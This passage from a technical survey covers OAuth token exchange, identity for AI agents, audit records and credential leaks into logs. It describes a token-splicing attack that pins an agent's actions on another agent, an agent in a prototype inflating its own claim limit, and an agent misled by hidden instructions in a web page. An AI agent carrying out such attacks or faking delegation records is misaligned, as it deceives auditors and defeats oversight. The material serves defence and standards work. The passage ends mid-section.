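An attacker controls Agent-X, which holds a token naming Alice as the subject and itself as the actor. The attack then has three steps:

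1. Agent-X obtains a credential that identifies Agent-N. It might copy one from a log or shared infrastructure, or Agent-N might cooperate and hand one over.
2. Agent-X sends the authorization server its token for Alice as the subject token and Agent-N's credential as the actor token.
3. The server finds that both are valid and issues a new token.

```
subject          Alice
current actor    Agent-N
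previous actor   Agent-X
access           read and write documents
```

According to this token, Alice's authority passed from Agent-X to Agent-N, although Agent-N had worked only for Bob. The server complied with RFC 8693, which doesn't require it to check that the two tokens come from the same task. It could have refused if Alice's token had contained a `may_act` claim naming only Agent-Y, but that claim is optional.

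The paper's argument is based on the text of the standard and includes hypothetical examples, such as a radiology agent gaining access to a cancer doctor's notes. It doesn't report an attack on a working server.

### What the spliced token leaves unproved

OAuth delegates authority through token exchange. If Agent-N willingly gave Agent-X its credential and the server approved the exchange, then Agent-X did pass Alice's authority to Agent-N, so the paper's claim that the delegation "never actually occurred" isn't obviously right. The delegation may have been improper, but the token describes it accurately.

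The token still leaves several things unproved:

- **Permission.** Nothing shows that Alice, or a policy set on her behalf, allowed Agent-X to involve Agent-N.
- **Agent-N's participation.** If Agent-X copied the credential, Agent-N may know nothing about the exchange.
- **Who uses the token.** The server returns the new token to Agent-X. If it is a bearer token, Agent-X can use it, and the resource server will log Agent-N as the current actor.
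- **The task.** Nothing connects Agent-N's credential to the work that Alice requested.

The third gap is the worst for an audit log because it attributes the action to the wrong software. It also weakens the defence of RFC 8693 that earlier actors are only informational, because Agent-N is the current actor in this token and the resource server is entitled to rely on its name when deciding whether to allow the request.

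The `client_id` claim might reveal the attack. If the server includes this claim, it should identify the client that requested the exchange, here Agent-X. But a mismatch between that client and the actor doesn't prove an attack, because several agents may legitimately share one client.

### Objections and replies

The paper addresses three objections. The first is that records of earlier actors are only informational. The paper argues that auditors will use any identity data that reaches a log, so false data can lead them to blame the wrong party. The second is that OAuth assumes a trustworthy authorization server. The paper replies that the server in the attack is honest and the attacker supplies mismatched tokens. The third is that unsigned steps let companies remove names for privacy. The paper proposes replacing each removed step with a signed note, because otherwise nobody can distinguish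 a legitimate removal from a splice.

Ayesha Dissanayaka, co-author of the consent proposal for agents, agreed there was a gap but doubted that a token could list every future actor, since agents often discover which other agents they need only as they work. Dissanayaka suggested requiring the `aud` of the subject token to match the `sub` of the actor token. In the example, the `aud` of Alice's token would be Agent-X, so the server would reject Agent-N's credential.

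Chiradeep (2026) supported this check but found a way around it. Agent-X could first ask the authorization server for a version of Alice's token meant for Agent-N. If the server issued it without checking whether Agent-X may delegate to Agent-N, the splice would happen one step earlier. The server therefore needs to approve each new delegation, either by policy or by asking the user. That adds a round trip at every hop, and a server outage would stop all delegation between agents. Exact matching also fails when the token names `agent-x-service` and the credential names one copy of it, `agent-x-instance-47`.

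Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied on 12 March that accepting an exchange is a risk decision for each authorization server. He favoured more security guidance over new mandatory rules, and thought a standard for actor chains should have its own document. He also rejected the paper's comparison with a flaw in Microsoft Entra's actor tokens, because that flaw had different causes. Chiradeep conceded that the link was weaker than first presented and narrowed the request to naming the attacks in the specification. In the same message, Chiradeep asserted that no mainstream authorization server checks the integrity of delegation chains, but offered no survey to support this.

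### Proposed repairs

Most of the proposed fixes add evidence about each hop. They differ in who vouches for that evidence, which determines how well they would deal with Agent-X.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, or sets of rules, by combining two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In the "declared" profiles, the authorization server vouches for the chain, so the evidence fails if an agent colludes with its own server. In the "verified" profiles, each agent also signs a proof of its step, covering the previous state of the chain, the next recipient and the time. Tokens may disclose the full chain, a subset that the server selects, or only the current actor. A bank might disclose only the current actor to hide from its fraud-checking service which systems handled a payment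 earlier.

Agent-X couldn't add Agent-N to a verified chain with only a copied credential, because it would also need Agent-N's signing key, but a cooperating Agent-N could still sign. All six profiles give the workflow a single identifier, `acti`, which stays the same throughout. If every service logged it, an investigator could collect all the entries for one workflow, which comes close to identifying the run. A renewal by the same actor doesn't add a step, which partly answers Binula's question.

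**Signed delegation receipts.** The chain-splicing paper suggests that the authorization server sign a short statement for each exchange, recording the two agents, the time and the access allowed. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version. Its `delegation_chain` claim contains a record for each hop, signed by the server and optionally by the delegating agent. The claim can also preserve the limits set at each hop, which `act` does not.

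A receipt by itself wouldn't prevent the splice, because the server would sign a receipt for the exchange it had just approved, and Agent-X, as the delegating agent, would sign it too. The check before signing does help, and the draft lets the server pause to ask the user for approval.

The OAuth working group is also developing transaction tokens, which are short-lived tokens for calls inside one organisation or other trust domain. A token service creates one when a request arrives from outside, and the internal services pass it along. The token carries the user's identity and the context of the request. Unlike passthrough, sharing the token between these services is safe by design, because it is meant for the whole domain. A transaction identifier in the token can link the services' logs, but the token doesn't automatically list every service that handled it. It also isn't meant to leave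 the domain.

**Identity chaining.** IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) describes how to preserve identity information when a request crosses into another organisation. The first organisation exchanges the request's token for a signed grant, which the second accepts in return for a local token. The specification is closer to becoming a standard than the drafts on actor chains, as IETF (2026) invited final comments until 11 May on publishing it as a Proposed Standard. However, Liu and colleagues note that it doesn't define how to represent the claims that the servers copy, so the second organisation's log may name the user but not the agents.

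The authorization server could keep a ledger of delegations, and services could check incoming chains against it. This would expose a chain that no server had approved. But if the server wrote its entries from completed exchanges, the ledger would also contain the spliced delegation.

| Repair | What it proves | What it discloses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared actor-chain profiles | The server vouches for the order of actors | Full chain, a subset or the current actor | Trust in the server; new token rules |
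| Verified actor-chain profiles | Each agent signed its own step | The same three choices | A key for every agent; stored proofs |
| Signed delegation receipts | The server approved each hop; the delegating agent may confirm it | The agents at each hop, and often their limits | Larger tokens; signature checks |
| Transaction tokens | Calls belong to one transaction in one domain | User and request context, to services in the domain | A token service; no use outside the domain |
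| Identity chaining | The second domain accepted the first's statement | Whatever claims the servers copy | Trust between domains; an extra exchange |
| Server-side ledger | The server recorded the delegation | Little in the token; the history to anyone with access | Lookups, storage and dependence on the server |

The two drafts on actor chains and delegation records date from June 2026 and aren't standards. Neither fully handles work that splits among several agents and comes back together.

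### A prototype and a production system

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a related design with signatures on each request and separate evidence of the original authorization. The prototype passed a made-up medical claim from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's. It rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. The exception came in a test of one component that checked the order of the agents but not whether one of them had widened its permissions.

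In a separate test, the hospital's agent had the secret key that the participants shared to protect the authorization evidence. The agent raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000 and produced new evidence that passed the checks. Because the key was shared, the insurer could tell only that someone with the key had made the evidence. This supports giving each agent its own signing key, as the verified profiles do. The security checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds and the full message was 3.87 kilobytes, but the timing came from one computer and excluded network delays.

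Records of delegation can also be false without an attacker. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports three faults in a commercial AI platform during normal operation:

- A gateway failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, and gave the session a wider, global context instead of refusing it.
- A service reported that a user had entered a workspace when the step that limited their access had failed. The audit record showed a delegation that didn't exist.
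- The platform accepted valid credentials from add-on programs without verifying that the programs themselves were genuine.

Tallam, who works for Kamiwaza AI, acknowledges that three cases from one system don't prove the paper's general model. The third case describes a weakness, not a known misuse, and none of the three involves a long chain of agents. The second case is still a useful warning about the repairs, because if software records a delegation before confirming that it worked, signing the record makes the error look more reliable.

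## Proposals for identities and audit records specific to agents

The fixes for delegation chains assume that each actor has a name, but they mostly don't specify what the name refers to. "crm-tidy" could mean a product, the copy of it on one server, or the run that began at 02:00. Designers of agent identities must choose among these, and their choice limits what an investigator can later learn from a log.

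### What an identifier could refer to

| What gets the identifier | Example | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that crm-tidy calls | Check other products that use the same model |
| Software product | crm-tidy 2.1 | Repair it or switch it off everywhere |
| Deployed instance | The copy on the sales department's server | Inspect that copy's settings and stored data |
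| Run | The execution that began at 02:00 | Find its instructions, inputs and other actions |
| Sub-agent | A helper that the run started to compare addresses | Separate the helper's actions from its parent's |

These levels don't nest neatly, since one run can call several models. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that "sub-agent" describes a position in a chain rather than a kind of software, so the same program can be a sub-agent in one task and take instructions directly from a user in the next.

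Standards groups are still working out how to identify agents. At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group and WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), which works on identities for running software, held a joint session that discussed what an OAuth client identifier is supposed to identify. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that people in the field haven't always been precise about the difference between a piece of software and one instance of it. Flanagan asks what information the receiving service needs when an agent creates a sub-agent. The answer depends on the purpose. A shop deciding whether to accept an order may only need to know that the buyer has authority to place it, while an investigator would want to identify the specific run.

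In *How to Count AIs*, the legal and philosophical scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and sends out a group of small Qwen agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection, which called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Arbel et al. ask whether the Claudes are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

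Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misbehavior won't change what Betty does. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them gets punished, the law has to treat them as one. On this view, neither the model nor the conversation is automatically the right unit, because either could contain several sets of goals or share one with others.

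An audit log can't establish thick identity. It can show that one process started seventeen others, but not whether all eighteen had the same goal. Engineers can design the log without settling that question. If each process has its own identifier and the log records which process started it, an investigator can later treat the eighteen as one agent or as many. The investigator can't separate them if they all share an identifier. The build number in the story has this weakness, because any number of runs could use the same build, and it is also the agent's own description of itself.

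### How running software gets a credential

Engineers call a running piece of software a workload, and they already have ways to identify one without giving it a password. The best known is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which defines a format for workload identifiers and for the signed documents that prove them. A companion program, SPIRE, issues the documents. WIMSE is developing related standards. Details vary, but crm-tidy would get its credential roughly like this:

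1. The company registers crm-tidy with an identity service and lists facts that distinguish it from other software, such as the server it runs on and the system account it runs under.
2. When a copy of crm-tidy starts, it asks for a credential. The identity service checks those facts with the machine or the cloud platform.
3. The copy generates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private key to itself.
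4. The identity service signs a document containing the copy's identifier, its public key and an expiry time that is usually not far off.
5. The copy presents this document to other services and proves that it holds the private key. Before the document expires, it gets a new one.

Under WIMSE, as Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe it, this credential is never a bearer token. A thief who found the document in a log couldn't use it without the private key. That is a large improvement on the shared key to svc-sales. If the customer database accepted the new credential, its entry for the 02:00 deletion might look like this:

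```
02:00:07  principal=spiffe://example.com/sales/crm-tidy
          action=delete  target=customer/4182
```

The entry is good evidence of which software connected to the database, but it contains nothing about Dana or the task. It identifies the run only if the company gives each run a separate identifier, which SPIFFE permits but doesn't require. The identity service checks what is running, not what the program has read, so a copy of crm-tidy that had followed instructions in a malicious note would still receive a valid credential.

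South is similarly concerned that a workload's identity confirms what the workload is but not how it behaves, and wants an agent's identity to include its model, version and capabilities. South also sees a problem when an agent deals with other companies. SPIRE can verify crm-tidy's identity because the company controls the machines that SPIRE inspects. An outside supplier can't inspect those machines, so it has to trust the company's claim about what crm-tidy is.

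### From research proposals to the OpenID Foundation's paper

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and attaching information that other parties could look up. Arbel and colleagues place this among the approaches that could provide thin identity but not thick identity. Early in 2025, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth with credentials for agents so that a service could check which person had delegated authority to an agent.

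South then edited the OpenID Foundation's white paper of October 2025. It concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent stays inside one organisation and the user is present, and less well when the agent crosses into another organisation or runs for days. It describes several forms an agent's identity could take. According to the paper, companies are most likely to use an enhanced service account, which adds fields such as `agent_model` and `agent_version` to an ordinary workload identity. An agent could instead have a sub-identity derived from its user's session, which keeps the agent linked to the user. Several organisations could also agree to recognise each other's agent identities. Finally, each instance of an agent could have a globally unique identifier and manage its own keys. Only this last form would distinguish instances by design, and it is the furthest from what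 companies run today.

The white paper also describes an agent in a team's chat channel that may take instructions from five people with different permissions. Most token designs do not cover this case, and no widely used protocol supports it. A token with a single `sub` value would have to identify one of the five people, identify the team as a whole, or leave the user unidentified.

The white paper suggests an experimental extension to SCIM, a standard that companies already use to create and remove employees' accounts across many services. The extension would add a record type for agents, with attributes, group memberships and owners. An investigator who found an agent's name in an old log could then look up the people responsible for it. The white paper also recommends that companies delete an agent's identity completely when they retire it. A company that did this would need to archive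 the ownership record first, or investigators could no longer look up who owned the agent.

None of this had closed the gaps that NIST and George Fletcher pointed out in 2026.

### Separate records from the user, the agent and the service

Kuehlewind of Ericsson and Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT published their design for audit records on 18 May 2026. They object that a traditional log records an event such as "payment executed" without connecting it to what the user asked for, who approved it, or which agents passed the request along. In their design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, which include shared identifiers so that someone can join them later.

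The draft defines four types of record:

- An **interaction record** covers what passes between the user and the agent, such as prompts, approvals and refusals. It can also cover conversations between agents.
- A **delegation record** shows one party giving authority to another, with its limits.
- An **authorization transition record** shows a change in what the agent may do, such as a new approval or a withdrawn one.
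- An **action record** shows something the agent did to another system.

Suppose Dana asks a purchasing agent called office-buyer for two monitors, for €600 at most. The agent starts a sub-agent, quote-finder, to collect prices. The cheapest suitable pair costs €640, so office-buyer asks Dana for more money, and Dana agrees. Simplified, and with invented identifiers, the records would be:

```
trace=t-58 (the same in every record)

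DANA'S APP
int-101   interaction    "Order two monitors for up to €600"
int-103   interaction    office-buyer asks for €640; Dana approves
                         parent=int-101
auth-104  transition     limit €600 -> €640  trigger=user_approval
                         parent=int-103

OFFICE-BUYER
del-102   delegation     office-buyer -> quote-finder
                         scope=quotes.read  parent=int-101
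act-105   action         place_order  target=shop.example  total=€640
                         on_behalf_of=dana  parent=int-103

SHOP
svc-106   service        order 7781 accepted  total=€640
                         parent=act-105
```

The draft's "audit context" includes the trace identifier, the parent identifiers, the current actor, the person the actor works for, the delegation chain and the permissions in force. Each participant passes the context to the next, either inside the access token or in the headers of a web request. The trace identifier stays the same for the whole workflow, so it can identify the run, which ordinary log entries don't record.

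If twenty monitors arrived instead of two, an investigator could search for `t-58` and compare the shop's record with office-buyer's. If the shop recorded twenty and office-buyer recorded two, either something went wrong between them or one record is false. If both recorded twenty, the mistake happened between Dana's instruction and the order.

The draft describes an action record's parent as the interaction that "motivated" the action, but the agent itself passes along the parent's identifier, so the identifier is weaker evidence than it looks. If quote-finder had read a web page containing hidden instructions to buy twenty, office-buyer could still name Dana's approval as the parent of the order. The trail would be complete but give the wrong cause, and the investigator would need the text that quote-finder read to find the real one.

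### Attestation and the transparency log

Attestation, one of two optional mechanisms that make the records harder to fake, is a signed statement about a record or the system that produced it. In the weakest form, office-buyer signs its own record. In a stronger form, the machine supplies evidence of which software was running and how it was configured, and a separate verifier checks that evidence. If no such evidence exists, the participants can record its absence.

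A transparency log is a list that its operator can add to but can't change without detection. When someone registers a record, the log returns a receipt. From then on, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed or alter its contents. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want participants to register consequential records before they leave the system that made them, or as soon as the network allows.

Attestation is therefore evidence of a record's origin, and the receipt is evidence that the record existed at a certain time. A record can have both and still be false, like the delegation record on Tallam's commercial platform. To protect against false records, the draft relies on an independent record from the other side. The shop's entry should describe the request the shop received, regardless of what office-buyer reported sending.

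The draft is inconsistent about which party produces the action record. Its overview assigns action records to the agent and gives services records of their own, but its later definition places the action record at the boundary "where the action took effect", which suggests that the service produces it. A record from the agent would be weaker evidence, since the design rests on not trusting the agent. The sample token also contradicts the text. According to the text, a token's `sub` names the user when the user is a person, and the delegation chain stays in `act`. The sample puts `agent-42` in `sub`, has no `act` claim, and names the user only in a list inside a new `audit` claim. A database that followed RFC 8693 would therefore log the agent as the user. Kuehlewind and Birkholz do, however, call their field names placeholders.

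According to the draft, the design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the roles collude. An agent and its recorder can also collude if one program runs both, so the draft calls for an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log. It lists eleven further pieces of work, including the record formats and the web headers, and reports no implementation. This first version was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

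### The AUDIT session

Kuehlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to set up a working group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). They sent a draft charter to the OAuth group in May 2026. They also wrote to the WIMSE group, where an engineer, Kieran Sweeney, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or homemade session tokens instead of OAuth. Such guidance would be useful because much of what agents do today involves a step without OAuth, and a cookie has no field for an audit context. A cooperative agent could, however, put the context in a separate header.

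The IETF declined the first request for a meeting on 6 July, according to the proposal's history in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). But the November meeting included a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to discuss a problem and gauge interest before it creates a group. The agenda gave Kühlewind ten minutes for the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Three speakers had five minutes each for use cases: Jonathan Rosenberg on end users, Warren Kumari on companies setting up cloud services, and Nick Steele on auditing audio and text. The chairs reserved half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ten minutes for formal questions to the room. They barred presentations of specific solutions.

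It remains unclear how the room answered those questions, and whether the IETF will create the group.

### Web Bot Auth

The audit architecture is mainly for agents that connect through programming interfaces. An agent that clicks through ordinary web pages needs another way to identify itself, because Dana's cookie makes its requests look like Dana's. Web Bot Auth is a proposal at the IETF for agents to sign their web requests. The agent's operator, say assistant.example, creates a key pair and publishes the public key. The agent signs chosen parts of each request with the private key and adds the signature to the headers. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check doesn't depend on the agent's network address, so websites can still recognize the operator after it moves its servers.

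A shop that logged the result could write:

```
14:31:09  principal=dana@example.com  action=add_to_basket
          signed_by=assistant.example  software="Chrome"
```

The signature shows that assistant.example's software sent the request. It doesn't identify the run or prove that Dana asked for anything. South explains that Web Bot Auth authenticates the agent's platform to the website, to show that it is a responsible visitor, whereas workload identity supports detailed permissions for private data.

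The proposal has had strong support among engineers. At a July 2025 session on Web Bot Auth, participants were asked whether the IETF was the right place for the work; 120 said yes and one said no (IETF, 2025). South adds that the web companies Cloudflare and Vercel were working on the proposal with Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents.

But operators have to choose to sign. Those that run agents in the cloud have a good reason to, because many websites block unknown bots and might let signed ones through. South expects this could produce a two-tier web, where identified agents get more access than anonymous ones. The operator of an agent in Dana's own browser has less reason to sign, because the shop already accepts Dana's cookie and a signature might only invite extra checks. So auditors can treat a signature as good evidence that an agent made a request, but they have hardly any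 reason to attribute an unsigned request to a person.

### Tracking people through their agents

The privacy objection is that an identifier that lets an investigator follow an agent between services also lets the services follow its user. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs all these details, but somebody might be able to piece them together if the services could match the agent's identifiers.

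Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept the danger. Their audit context would tell an outside company how large a workflow was, how it was structured and who had taken part earlier. Even a transparency log that holds only a hash, a short code calculated from the record, reveals that some interaction took place at a certain time. They suggest several protections:

- Keep prompts and other content out of the log and register only their hashes.
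- Encrypt the trace identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it.
- Use a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to match them.
- Replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code when a request leaves the organisation, and keep the key to the code at home.

South also mentions cryptographic proofs, which could show that an agent is allowed to read medical data without revealing the agent's identity, but considers them hard to combine with existing identity standards.

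These protections would stop a good deal of casual tracking, but they would also make investigations harder. If the shop's log contained a code instead of "Dana, office-buyer, quote-finder", the shop would have to ask Dana's company what the code meant. That is acceptable in a dispute over monitors. But if the company itself were under suspicion, or had deleted the key, the shop's record would be of little use as independent evidence of who was involved. Flanagan's narrower point is that a service can learn that it is dealing with an agent without learning whose agent it is. This avoids the conflict, and it is enough for a service that only wants to treat agents differently.

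### Identity without authority

Flanagan also argues that knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it. A hijacked AI agent that buys office equipment still has its own keys, so it can sign an order for twenty monitors.

One response is to collect signed evidence of the user's decision as well as the agent's identity. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which does this for purchases. Dana signs an "intent mandate" to give a general instruction and a "cart mandate" to approve a particular basket. A cart mandate for two monitors at €640 would be far better evidence of Dana's decision than a token that lets office-buyer spend money in general. But the protocol also lets an agent generate the cart mandate itself when the user has authorised the purchase in advance and the conditions match exactly. Dana has then signed only the general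 instruction, and a dispute would depend on whether the basket met it.

Services can also check an agent's authority themselves. *Know Your Agent* (August 2026) is a briefing for senior managers by Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital. It recommends that a service make three checks on every consequential request an agent sends. The service should verify the operator's signature, confirm that the person's permission covers this exact action and hasn't expired or been cancelled, and then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap, even if the permission is valid. The last check is the most likely to stop a hijacked agent whose permission is too broad.

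### Agents that don't declare themselves

All of these schemes depend on agents identifying themselves. Loosemore warns that many may not, especially those that work in a person's own browser or on their phone. The briefing advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

Loosemore proposes putting controls on the action, whoever performs it. Before something expensive or irreversible happens, the service asks the person for fresh confirmation. Afterwards it sends a receipt and offers a way to challenge or undo the result. An agent that hides its identity faces the same spending cap as one that declares it. This makes more sense than the rule in the briefing's own diagram, "No signature, no entry". A service can enforce that rule on an entrance reserved for agents, but an undeclared agent will use the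 customer login.

South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds, and warns that people who face a stream of confirmation requests start approving them without reading. The service must therefore ask rarely enough that people take each request seriously, which means deciding in advance which actions are consequential. Loosemore is encouraged by early payment schemes but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing, where a person's instruction is harder to reduce to an amount and a date.

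The confirmation should also reach the person through a channel the agent doesn't control. South recommends an existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends the request and a description of the action to the user's device. If Dana's browser were used to order monitors, the shop could then log an approval from Dana's phone next to the order. The log still wouldn't show whether Dana or an agent had filled the basket, and an agent that controlled the phone could have given the approval itself.

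## Identifying a credential in a log without storing it

An agent that doesn't declare itself still has to present a credential. If the log identified that credential, an investigator could collect every action taken with it and ask the issuer who received it. Writing a bearer token itself into the log is unsafe because anyone who reads it there can use it.

The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* says that logs can expose sensitive values to people who are allowed to use the log platform but shouldn't see that information. Model Context Protocol warns that someone who obtains a token logged on a server can send requests that look legitimate to the service receiving them. The log is then weaker evidence, because the thief's requests appear in it under Dana's name.

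### How agents copy secrets

Ordinary software usually sends a token only in the header of a web request, so a developer can set the logging code to skip that header. An agent may copy a secret several times. Suppose Alice pastes an API key into a prompt. The agent puts the key into a shell command, and its harness saves the command as a tool argument. The command fails and prints its settings, including the key. The harness passes this output back to the model, which repeats the key while explaining the error. The saved transcript now contains four copies of the key, and Alice knows only about the one she pasted. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) also lists memory stores, generated code and error reports as places where copies end up.

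*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) looked for such copies in all 45 sessions of one coding agent on one developer's computer, from April to October 2026. It searched the 102,233 raw records for text that looked like a credential, such as a GitHub token or a password assignment, and found it in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. Of these, 44 were the developer's prompts, 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were tool arguments. Only 208 records matched a token format with high confidence, and they contained five different tokens. The study covers one developer and one product, so it can't show how common leaks are, but it does show how often an agent can repeat a secret.

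Shell output can expose credentials even when nobody pastes one. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, searched the code and text for credentials, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake secrets. They confirmed 1,708 problems in 520 skills. Of the 1,371 problems in skills that were careless rather than malicious, 1,007 came from debugging statements that printed a credential. Agent harnesses feed printed text to the model, so debugging output meant for a developer becomes part of the conversation.

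*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) suggests caution about counts based on pattern matching. An automated search of a different registry, with about 48,700 skills, flagged 2,511 that seemed to print a credential. The researchers checked the 433 with the clearest signs by hand and found that only 22 printed a real secret. The rest printed text such as host names, file paths and masked previews. A sample of the other flagged skills suggested about 125 more leaks. Chen and colleagues' sandbox runs are stronger evidence than a pattern match, but many of Khan and K S's 1,326 records could be false alarms.

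Configuration files also collect secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a new shell command. If the user chooses "allow always", it saves the exact command, including any token in it, in a settings file inside the project. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The scan found this settings file in 428 packages, and credentials in 33 files across 30 packages. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* reported the problem in April 2026.

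GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid, in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warned that malware could search the predictable places where MCP software keeps credentials, including application logs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that scans of stored files miss some leaked secrets, because an agent can leak a secret in output that nobody saves in a form a scanner can read.

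### Five substitutes for the secret

A log can identify a credential without containing it. The database could add any of these fields to an entry (the values are invented and shortened):

```
02:00:07  principal=dana@example.com  action=delete  target=customer/4182

          token_id=90417                    identifier kept beside the token
          jti=7c1e-44d0                     unique ID inside the token
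          token_sha256=Vb3k...              plain hash
          token_hmac=hmac-sha256:61ac...    keyed hash
          key_thumbprint=NzbL...            thumbprint of the client's key
```

The issuer can give each secret a separate, public identifier. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists a `token_id` field for this. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and distributes secrets, gives each of its tokens an "accessor". Mitchell's *How to read the audit log in the syslog (hmac-sha256)* (2016) explains that Vault can log the accessor in plain text while hiding the token. The weakness of this method is that someone who finds a leaked token can't work out its identifier from the token itself. They have to ask the issuer, which must have kept a record linking the two.

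A JWT can contain a `jti` claim, a unique ID that the issuer chooses for that token. The `jti` is safe to log because nobody can rebuild a signed token from it. An investigator who finds the whole token can decode it, read the `jti` and search the logs for it. This doesn't work for opaque tokens, which have no readable claims, or for JWTs whose issuer left the claim out.

A log can identify a credential by storing a plain hash of it. A hash function such as SHA-256 always gives the same code for the same text, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the code. OWASP's *Annotated Application Security Verification Standard*, a security checklist from a non-profit, bars credentials from logs but accepts session tokens in hashed form.

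A log can identify a credential by its HMAC, a hash calculated with a secret key. Someone who reads the log but doesn't have the key can't check a guessed credential against the hash. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault applies HMAC-SHA256 to most text in its audit log. An investigator who has a suspicious token can send it to Vault's `/sys/audit-hash` endpoint and search the log for the HMAC it returns. Vault doesn't hash numbers or true/false values, so a PIN sent as a number would appear in plain text. HashiCorp advises customers to send all sensitive values as text.

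The thumbprint depends on a different kind of token, one that is useless to a thief who doesn't also have a key.

### Searching for a leaked token

Suppose an engineer finds crm-tidy's access token in a transcript that a colleague attached to a public bug report at 13:50. The customer database logs a SHA-256 hash of each token it accepts. The engineer first revokes the token, then calculates its hash and searches the log:

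```
SEARCH  token_sha256="Vb3k..."

09:12:40  principal=dana@example.com  action=merge   target=customer/5177
          ip=10.0.4.17
09:12:58  principal=dana@example.com  action=delete  target=customer/5178
          ip=10.0.4.17
14:36:51  principal=dana@example.com  action=export  target=customer/all
          ip=203.0.113.80
```

The first two requests came from the agent's usual machine and match its trace. The third came from an outside address after the transcript became public and doesn't appear in the trace, so a thief probably sent it. A search for Dana's name would have mixed these entries with everything she did herself that day. The hash doesn't show who sent each request, because all three used the same token. The engineer has to work that out from the times, the addresses and the trace.

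GitHub's audit log supports this kind of search. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced hashed tokens and keys for Git activity, such as downloading or uploading code. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes the current fields: `hashed_token`, the type of credential, and the access the token allows. These fields appear only for actions outside GitHub's website, so an agent that clicks through the site in Alice's browser leaves no token hash to search for.

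GitHub's command for Mac and Linux writes the token's hash in base64, a compact text format, but its PowerShell script for Windows writes the same hash in hexadecimal. GitHub's sample search uses base64 without the equals sign that the Mac and Linux command would put at the end. An engineer who searches for the wrong form could find nothing and mistakenly conclude that nobody had used the token. Searching first for a token with known activity would guard against this.

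### Why a six-digit code is different

A log reader could try to discover a token by hashing guesses until one matches. If the token contains 128 random bits and the reader can test ten billion guesses a second, this would take 2¹²⁷ guesses on average, or about 5 × 10²⁰ years. The hash of such a token is therefore safe to keep even if many people can read the log.

A six-digit code has only a million possible values. At the same speed, the attacker could test all of them in a ten-thousandth of a second, and even an old laptop would be fast enough. The SHA-256 hash of 123456 begins `8d969eef`, and anyone who hashed every six-digit code would find it. The attacker gains little if the code expired a minute after the user received it, but a permanent PIN would still work.

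A salt, a random value that the system adds before hashing, doesn't stop an attacker who can read it from guessing the code, because the attacker can add it to each of the million guesses. An HMAC does, as long as the key stays secret and the attacker can't get the system to calculate HMACs on request. Anyone allowed to use Vault's `/sys/audit-hash` could submit all million codes and look for each result in the log. A company that logs short codes this way should limit who can use that endpoint and watch for large numbers of requests.

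User names, telephone numbers and customer numbers have the same weakness as the six-digit code. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* gives numeric user IDs as an example of values that people can recover from hashes in practice.

### Tokens tied to a key

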